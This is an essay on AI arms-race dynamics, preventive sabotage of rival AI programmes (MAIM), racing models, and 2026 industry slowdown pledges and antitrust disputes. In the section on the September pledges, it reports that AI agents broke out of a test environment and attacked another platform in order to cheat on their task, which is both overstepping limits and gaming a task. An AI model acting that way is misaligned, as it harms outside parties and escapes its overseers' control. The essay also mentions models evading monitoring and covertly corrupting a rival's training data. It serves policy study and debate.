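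But each government would have to trust the processor. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. American lawmakers had recently proposed that exported chips should report their location, and the regulator suspected that the H20 contained hidden means of tracking it or switching it off. Nvidia denied this. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the processor's design so that both countries could examine it. Each would still need to know that the chips in the other's data centres matched the design, and that the other government, with its own engineers and plenty of time, had not found a way to disable them.

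## Attacking a rival's AI programme before it succeeds

A government that bombed its rival's data centres would be launching a preventive attack, like Sparta's war on Athens as Thucydides explained it. It would be acting on what the rival might do some years later with AI that did not yet exist, rather than forestalling an attack already under way.

### When a growing rival is worth attacking

Suppose A and B are in a dispute over something worth 1. If they fight now, A wins with chance *p*₁. If A waits, B's AI will make B stronger, and A's chance will fall to *p*₂. War costs A *c*A and B *c*B.

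By fighting now, A can expect *p*₁ − *c*A. If A waits, it will have to bargain with a stronger B. B could then get 1 − *p*₂ − *c*B by fighting and will accept no less, which leaves A with at most *p*₂ + *c*B. So A does better by attacking now if

*p*₁ − *c*A > *p*₂ + *c*B, which means *p*₁ − *p*₂ > *c*A + *c*B.

The declining side attacks if its chance of winning will fall by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Fearon's condition for a first-strike advantage has the same form, but it compares striking first with striking second, rather than fighting now with fighting later.

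Suppose A's chance of winning would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. If each side loses 0.15 by fighting, A can expect 0.35 from fighting now and at most 0.25 from waiting, so it attacks. If the losses rise to 0.25 each, as they might if B could retaliate with nuclear weapons, A can expect 0.25 from fighting and as much as 0.35 from waiting. A then has no need to attack, provided B offers it a reasonable share.

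This leaves out the concessions B could make today. B might hand over most of what the two are disputing while A is still strong, but A would have to wonder whether B would take it back later.

A may also doubt that B's AI will succeed. If A puts the chance of success at *r*, it expects to lose only 0.4*r* by waiting. With war costs of 0.15 each, it should attack only if *r* is above 75%. Few governments are close to that sure. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have experienced it. This could make them slow to notice that they were losing control of an AI, but it also makes them less likely to start a war over one.

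### Which country would attack

In a RAND study of these pressures, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They reached the same conclusion in a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

Three of the variables in their analysis match parts of the calculation above: the size and speed of the expected shift in power, the chance that an attack would work, and how much the attacker would lose by it. The fourth is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. Canada, for example, is far weaker than the United States but has usually been comfortable with this because it did not expect an invasion. According to Burdette and Demelash, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive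 growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the changes to come quickly and the first country to keep its lead.

They also found that a country would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Suppose a country with AGI has a 0.9 chance of winning a war now and expects 0.5 once its rival catches up. It stands to lose 0.4, as A did. If its new weapons also protect it, it might lose only 0.05 from the fighting itself, and its rival 0.2, so it is better off attacking. A country that was behind would have to attack an enemy with better defences than its own and rely on a forecast of what AGI could do.

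The nearest precedent is more reassuring. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 until 1949 and never attacked the Soviet Union to stop it from building its own. But war would have been risky, because the United States had few bombs at first and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe.

Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, points out in the newsletter *Import AI 430* that explaining the power of advanced AI to governments may make them more willing to attack. Clark still thinks most people would find it crazy not to tell them. Secrecy would also be a poor safeguard, since leaders who learned about a rival's AI only during a crisis would have less time to check what they had heard.

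Role-playing games give some idea of how people might respond. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes one in which teams play governments and technology companies. In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI, and the game's developers say this concern has grown over time. This is the opposite of what Burdette and Demelash expect, though the players risk no real harm if they lose a war.

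RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a calmer exercise. Its organisers told players that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and later that an American company believed it had already built AGI. The players focused on finding out what was happening and giving the American government the staff and skills to understand it.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack.

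Under MAIM, states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the others could not safely let such a bid go ahead, because the rival would endanger everyone if it lost control of its superintelligence and would have everyone else at its mercy if it kept control, perhaps as the Spanish conquistadors had the Aztecs.

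A government could escalate its attacks gradually, beginning with espionage to learn how far its rival had got. It might then secretly spoil the training of an AI model, for instance by bribing an employee to alter the data. The company developing the model could lose months of work and blame its own engineers. Cyberattacks on a data centre's power supply or cooling would be harder to mistake for an accident. The last resort would be to destroy the data centres with missiles or bombs.

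Ideally, the threat of attack alone would deter a government from bidding for dominance. Suppose a bid uses resources worth 10 and brings gains worth 50 if it succeeds. If rivals could stop nine bids in ten, a bid would bring only 5 on average, so a sensible government wouldn't try. If they could stop only half, it would bring 25 on average, and trying would be worthwhile.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want states to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to strengthen their own economies and armed forces with AI. They present MAIM partly as a description of the current situation, because they think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the leading powers already live under MAIM, whether or not they have adopted it as a policy.

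### Whether this is a Hobbesian state of war

Two governments that had openly prepared to attack each other's data centres, but had not yet done so, would be at war by Hobbes's definition. MAIM is closer to Hobbes's state of nature than nuclear deterrence is. A second-strike force threatens retaliation for an attack, whereas MAIM threatens a country that has attacked nobody, because of what it may soon be able to do. Hobbes called this anticipation. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM therefore reverses the logic of the Cold War, because it relies on a first strike to keep order, while the superpowers kept the peace by making a first strike futile.

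The claim that MAIM already describes the world is harder to accept. The United States and China spy on each other's technology companies, but neither has announced that it would bomb data centres to stop a superintelligence, and Mazarr sees little sign that either is thinking this way. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Chinese experts, according to most reports, expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the most capable model. A will to fight that nobody has declared and few people suspect is not "sufficiently known" in Hobbes's sense. Adopting MAIM as a policy would make that will known, and so might create the state of war that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say already exists.

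MAIM might also involve a lot of fighting that the public never sees. A government that corrupts its rival's training runs every few months is already fighting, rather than just ready to fight, even if nobody has died.

Hobbes's farmer leaves his field bare because he fears someone will seize the harvest. A government that fears sabotage might likewise decide not to build a superintelligence. Hobbes counted the bare field among the miseries of war, but for supporters of MAIM the unbuilt superintelligence would be the intended result.

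### What would count as a bid for dominance

The threat of an attack can deter a country only if it knows what would provoke one. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) found no obvious point in the development of AI at which a rival should strike. AI improves in many small steps, and the most dangerous one may look much like the one before it, whereas missiles in Cuba were either there or not. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal would need changes to meet the conditions for deterrence.

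One possible line is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors too quickly for people to keep up. Rendall and colleagues think that war would be especially likely if a rival's AI were plainly going through one. But they say an early stage may have begun, because AI systems that write code have become so important in building new ones. A government that drew its line here would have to say how much of the work AI may do, and find out how much AI was doing inside a foreign company.

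A supporter of MAIM could reply that threats can work without exact limits. During the Cold War, neither side knew exactly what would make the other use nuclear weapons, and both avoided acts that might. That reply is fair for an act like invading West Germany, which no government could do by accident. But AI companies try to build better models every few months, so a government could cross an unclear line while its companies were only competing for customers.

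*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty whose members would accept limits on AI development and agree not to obstruct reasonable "Protective Actions" against a state that was trying to build a superintelligence. These could include narrowly targeted air strikes, but only after diplomacy had failed. The members would review each action to prevent abuse.

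Such a treaty would give governments fairer warning than MAIM does, because they would have agreed to the rules in advance. It would also provide a judgement other than the attacker's on whether the danger justified the attack, which people in the state of nature lack. But nobody could force a great power to accept an unfavourable review, so Hobbes would probably have called the treaty a covenant without a sword.

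### Whether a rival would notice in time

Rehman and colleagues doubt that any government could know enough about its rival's AI to justify starting a war. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American research institute IAPS, is more optimistic. If AI takes months or years to go from human level to superintelligence, China would probably have time to notice an American project and respond. A sudden breakthrough in methods could catch China off guard, though such a breakthrough would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress.

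Noticing something suspicious is easier than being sure of it. Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that B is close to superintelligence, and then a spy reports that it is. Such spies report this 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. A should now put the chance at about 31%, far below the 75% that would justify war in the earlier example. A second independent report would raise it to 64%, and a third to 88%.

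So A would need three independent sources, and spies are often less independent than they seem. The KGB officers who counted lighted windows in London all looked for the same thing because Moscow had told them to. A government anxious about AI could easily collect three reports that all repeat the same engineer's boast.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger would be a long period of uncertainty before AGI, since governments might misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. Faster and more open progress could therefore be safer. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is dangerous too, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security. Burdette and Demelash's findings also suggest that speed adds to the danger, since leaders who expect a rapid shift have more reason to attack. The openness Kreps recommends would help at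 any pace, but competitors in a hurry seem unlikely to provide it.

### What sabotage could achieve

Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, according to Rehman and colleagues. Even a successful attack might achieve little if the victim could replace its losses.

Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and its leading company needs four times today's stock to build a superintelligence. It will have enough in two years. Then suppose an attack destroys 90% of today's chips but spares the factories that make them. If new chips keep arriving on schedule, the country will be back to today's stock in about eleven months. It will reach four times that stock only three and a half months late, because most of the chips it needs had not been made at the time of the attack.

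Destroying the chip factories as well would cause a much longer delay. But many of the most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, so the attacker would be bombing a third party and damaging its own supply.

Attacks on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium, but Iran replaced them. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret programme. A government whose data centres had been bombed might likewise decide to spend far more on developing superintelligence.

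A defender of MAIM could reply that sabotage might be more effective than the example suggests if it destroyed research as well as chips. They could add that even a short delay may be worthwhile if the two sides use it to negotiate. But the two sides would have very little trust in each other after one had destroyed the other's data centres.

The country under threat could also protect its programme. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that no attacker could stop a programme by destroying a few buildings. MAIM, however, works only if data centres stay vulnerable. In Schelling's model, weapons that can survive an attack make both sides safer, which seems to support Burdette and Demelash. But a protected AI programme, unlike a missile in a submarine, might make its owner stronger every month. A rival that could not stop the programme later would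 have more reason to attack before the data centres were finished.

Katzke and Futerman accept that a race might not provoke an attack if the rival didn't know about the project, but keeping the project secret would also prevent inspectors from checking it.

MAIM may also encourage the haste it is supposed to prevent. Mazarr argues that a country reaching superintelligence before its rival struck could use it to block the attack. Each side would then want to get through the vulnerable period as fast as possible.

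### Escalation between nuclear powers

The two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. They cite Burdette and Demelash, as well as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025).

This doubt has some historical support. In 1963 the Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear programme and asked whether the Soviet Union might cooperate. It did not attack, even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Still, Kennedy had accepted some risk of nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues think a government might accept such a risk again if the alternative was a decisive advantage for its rival. They add that an AI race would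 make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

Milder sabotage carries less risk, but it is also less likely to work. Suppose that stopping B's programme is worth 0.4 to A and that a nuclear war would cost A 5. With some invented chances, A's choices look like this:

| | Cyberattack | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping the programme | 30% | 70% |
| Chance of starting a nuclear war | 1% | 10% |
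| Average gain | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Average loss | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The cyberattack is worth trying and the missile strike is not. But if the chance that a cyberattack leads to nuclear war is 3% instead of 1%, its average loss rises to 0.15 and A should leave B alone. Nobody can estimate such small chances well enough to be confident that the figure is 1% rather than 3%.

Threatening to retaliate deters cyberattacks only if the victim can tell who was responsible. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations might all stay secret. Training runs also sometimes fail because of ordinary faults, and a government that expected sabotage might retaliate for an attack that never happened.

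Rehman and colleagues fear that MAIM would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's progress almost to the point of paranoia. Root found that the possibility of pre-emptive strikes made a model of the race less stable. A supporter could reply that nuclear deterrence also looked terrifying, yet it kept the superpowers from fighting each other. But a country could avoid a nuclear strike by not attacking anyone, while under MAIM it would also have to convince a suspicious rival that it wasn't building a threatening AI.

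### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

The case for a preventive attack is much weaker if the declining side's nuclear weapons will go on protecting it, and Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that they will. To disarm a well-prepared enemy, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all its weapons at once, with a plan it could not test under real conditions. The defender could build decoys, move its weapons at random and find other ways to deliver them. It could also keep hackers out of the weapons' control systems by disconnecting them from outside networks, a point IAPS also makes.

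Fearon concludes that even a country with a huge economic and military lead from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. In the earlier calculation, the rival's weapons mean that war would still be very damaging and that the rival's position would not collapse. A country that expects to fall behind would do better to build more decoys than to bomb the leader's data centres.

Rendall and colleagues report the view that people may be no more able to judge whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power than gorillas are to work out how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to be certain either that Fearon is right or that deterrence will fail. A government would need to be fairly sure that deterrence will fail before it risked a nuclear war to prevent that failure.

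Mueller's reply holds even if Fearon is right, because a government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent might still attack. Fearon's argument could help prevent such an attack if it convinced enough generals.

Fearon worries more that AI will help small groups make biological and chemical weapons or turn the members of a society against one another. If he is right, sabotaging a rival government's programme would do little to reduce the main danger, and might make the rival less willing to help with it.

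### Restraint, assurance and resilience

Mueller distinguishes three ways to avert an attack on an AI programme: protecting the programme, threatening to retaliate, and making peace more attractive, for example by sharing technology. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM relies mainly on protection and on making peace more attractive.

Under this plan, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem, but thinks promises would give them something to build on. They could then work together against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon. The United States would also use its new capabilities with restraint, so that other countries did not expect it to subjugate them. It would gather better intelligence about AI in China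 and elsewhere, keep investing so as not to fall far behind, and above all make society harder to hurt by dispersing and guarding its data centres, improving its cybersecurity and preparing to keep essential services running during an attack. Frelinger and Mueller recommend similar precautions.

Strengthening defences resembles the Cold War remedy of making a first strike useless, and it requires less trust than disarmament. A stronger power grid threatens nobody, and it protects Americans from criminals and runaway AI as well as from China.

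Other parts of the plan could revive the security dilemma. Mazarr wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while concealing parts of its own. If China does the same, each will see the other spying and hiding. And when either country invests heavily to avoid falling behind, the other may conclude that it is trying to get ahead.

The plan also depends on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields. In biology, for instance, even a brilliant AI would have to wait for experiments. If Mazarr is right, no single month will decide which side dominates, and neither side will have a good moment to attack. A faster transition would leave less time for resilience to work, but it would also make MAIM harder to operate, because there would be less time to detect a dangerous project, agree that it had crossed a line and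 stop it.

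## AI companies that race because they distrust one another

AI companies can act before a rival does without attacking it, which is a commercial form of what Hobbes called anticipation. A company can release a model before it finishes testing, or move staff and chips from safety research to making the next model more capable. It can also build a system it considers dangerous because it expects a less careful company to build one anyway.

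Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Frontier Voices. But according to Lawfare, Anthropic has also said that it would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so too.

In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin writes that the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because none wants to slow down without assurance that the others won't take advantage. If that assurance would be enough for them to slow down, they are in an assurance game instead.

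### A race between careful teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works properly. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

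A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity, but it can also stand for a commercial stake in winning. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Teams' skill is spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is small, teams differ little in skill, so skimping on safety can easily decide the race.

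Suppose there are two teams, A and B, that *e* and *µ* are both 1, and that neither team knows its own skill or the other's. If A takes every precaution, B does best with a safety level of about 0.82. A's best reply to that is 0.70, B's best reply to 0.70 is 0.62, and so on down to 0.5, where neither gains by cutting further. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team can expect half of what it would get if both took every precaution.

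B first cuts its level of care from 1 to 0.82, even though it knows its rival is perfectly careful. It makes that cut because it wants to win, and distrust explains only the later cuts. Assurance about the other team's conduct would therefore not be enough to stop this race.

With *n* teams, the cuts stop when each team's safety is

*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. To see why, suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*.

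Adding teams makes the race more dangerous here because a team's own carelessness hurts it only if it wins. Each team becomes less likely to win but gains just as much by cutting corners.

Knowledge of the teams' skill usually adds to the danger too. These are the chances of disaster when *µ* is 2:

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
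| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak can win only by being careless. When all the teams know each other's skill, the danger comes from a close race. Suppose *e* is 1, so that a rival's victory is worth nothing to a team, and the leader is ahead of the second team by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win with a level just under 0.3, and it would prefer a 30% chance of success to a victory for the leader. The leader has to lower its safety level to 0.2 before the second team has nothing to gain, so the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.8, that chance would be only 20%.

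Making every team's skill public sometimes lowers the risk of disaster. With two teams, *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own skill and 42% if everyone's skill is public.

### How later models change the result

In the 2013 model there is one race, and a disaster hurts everybody equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead treats development as a series of steps, in which careful developers are slower and use more resources. The risk falls only on the careless developer, which gives each developer some reason to be careful.

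Suppose, for simplicity, that a careless developer always beats a careful one unless an accident ruins the careless one first, and that two careful developers have equal chances. Against a careful rival, carelessness then improves a developer's chances of winning only if the probability of an accident is below one half. This example fits a faulty product that embarrasses its maker, while the 2013 assumption better fits an AI that escapes everyone's control.

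*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) keeps the earlier model but adds a promise by the companies to share any enormous profits. A company has less reason to cut corners if losing the race is less bad for it, so the promise works like a lower *e*. In the table above, halving *e* reduces the danger from 60% to 20% for five teams that know nothing about anyone's skill. Tan proposed a similar division of the prize between governments, but nobody could make the winning government share it, whereas a court can enforce a contract between companies.

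### Companies under a common power

A company that loses the race may go bankrupt, but its employees survive and can look for other jobs. A company can also call the police if a rival steals its software. People in Hobbes's state of nature have no such protection. They also mainly endanger each other, whereas a careless AI company may do most of its harm to people outside the race.

The leading American AI companies are already subject to a government that could bind them all. If Congress required each of them to run the same safety tests, a careful company would no longer be at a disadvantage for running them. No common power controls the pace of AI because governments have chosen not to use their authority that way, although fear of falling behind China makes that choice harder to change.

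*Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways to stop work when a model shows dangerous abilities. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree in advance to pause together, hire a single auditor whose findings would trigger a pause, or obey a law requiring a pause, which is the only option that uses state power directly.

Hobbes would probably have preferred law to agreements between the companies. In chapter 22 of *Leviathan* he accepted leagues between states, which have no judge above them, but called leagues between subjects of one state "unnecessary to the maintaining of peace and justice". He thought such leagues unlawful if their purpose was evil or unknown to the state. American antitrust law restricts some agreements between competitors for a different reason, that they often harm customers.

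### The September pledges and the lawsuit

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their task. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies then asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

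In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a three-step plan (Amodei, 2026). First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

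Martin reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down. But agreeing in public is easy, so it was weak evidence that any of them would slow down.

Amodei wrote that the companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve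 competing products more slowly, and they want triple damages and a court order against the agreement.

The subscribers do not claim that the safety worries are fake. They cite public statements and press reports to argue that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. If a court accepted that reasoning, a company could harm its defence by asking whether cooperation was legal. The subscribers would still have to prove an agreement, since rivals may say similar things without one.

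### Whether safety excuses an agreement

An agreement between AI companies to slow down because racing is dangerous looks rather similar to a rule that the US Supreme Court ruled against in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, and it argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that competitors could not defend such a rule by arguing that competition itself was unreasonable.

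One antitrust expert raised this case in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of short opinions. Most contributors opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed official guidance. Another contributor recalled that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan.

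Antitrust law probably already allows some cooperation between AI companies. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Sharing a test for dangerous behaviour restricts competition much less than agreeing when to release the next model. But Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the mere risk of an investigation may deter even useful cooperation.

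The Trump administration called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A government can reasonably refuse to let powerful companies regulate themselves. But if it sets no limits either, a company willing to slow down if its rivals do has no lawful way to be sure that they will.

### A limit that both sides can check

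In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on AI development, with perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is roughly as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Researchers often use a closely related number, pretraining loss, which also falls as prediction improves.

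Companies would not go past each limit until they could understand and monitor their AI well enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November under the names of Altman and Greg Brockman, also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea in a reply on 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included Anthropic's record of pretraining loss. But Kaplan argued that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks.

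The first problem with a limit on loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Kaplan's figures, reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), show that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

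Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily game the measure by changing their training so that a model's loss looked worse although the model was no less capable. His third is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of AI that acts against people's intentions. Similarly, after the naval treaty of 1922, governments that had agreed to limit their battleships competed in building cruisers instead.

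A measure that is easy to game also prevents honest companies from reassuring their rivals. Suppose companies A and B agree to stop at a perplexity of 4, and B truthfully reports 4.5. If A knows that B could have produced that figure with a much stronger model, the report gives A no more assurance than B's promise. A may then break the limit out of distrust, even though B has kept it.

Kaplan would therefore also track what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These measures gauge the danger more directly but may be harder to agree on. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

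Outside evaluators could check how a company trained its model and calculated its figures. They could also confirm that the company was within the limit without telling its rivals how close it was. That secrecy could be useful because, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a company that learns it is just behind may cut its precautions to catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic have now published their loss records without having agreed on a limit, so each knows more about the other's progress but is no surer that the other will hold back.

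### Whether distrust is an excuse

Critics doubt that distrust is the main reason for the race. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes companies racing for market share and investors' money, and points out that Anthropic was winning and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A slowdown could help the leader keep its place. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Others asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

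Amodei (2026) answers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He had also said that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the leading AI companies down, according to Fortune (2026). Martin notes that Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares, which would be a real cost if investors lost interest in the meantime.

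These sacrifices are some evidence of sincerity, but a reputation for safety also attracts customers and staff. Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that other companies then copied those practices. Letting evaluators in may therefore be good for business as well as a concession.

Ambition and distrust can also work together. A company may want to win and still be willing to give up some of its profits if its rivals do the same. In his November essay, Amodei asks for a law that would require testing and evaluators and set speed limits on AI that improves itself. If the law bound every leading company and inspections were good enough to catch cheating, a company could no longer blame its haste on less careful American rivals.
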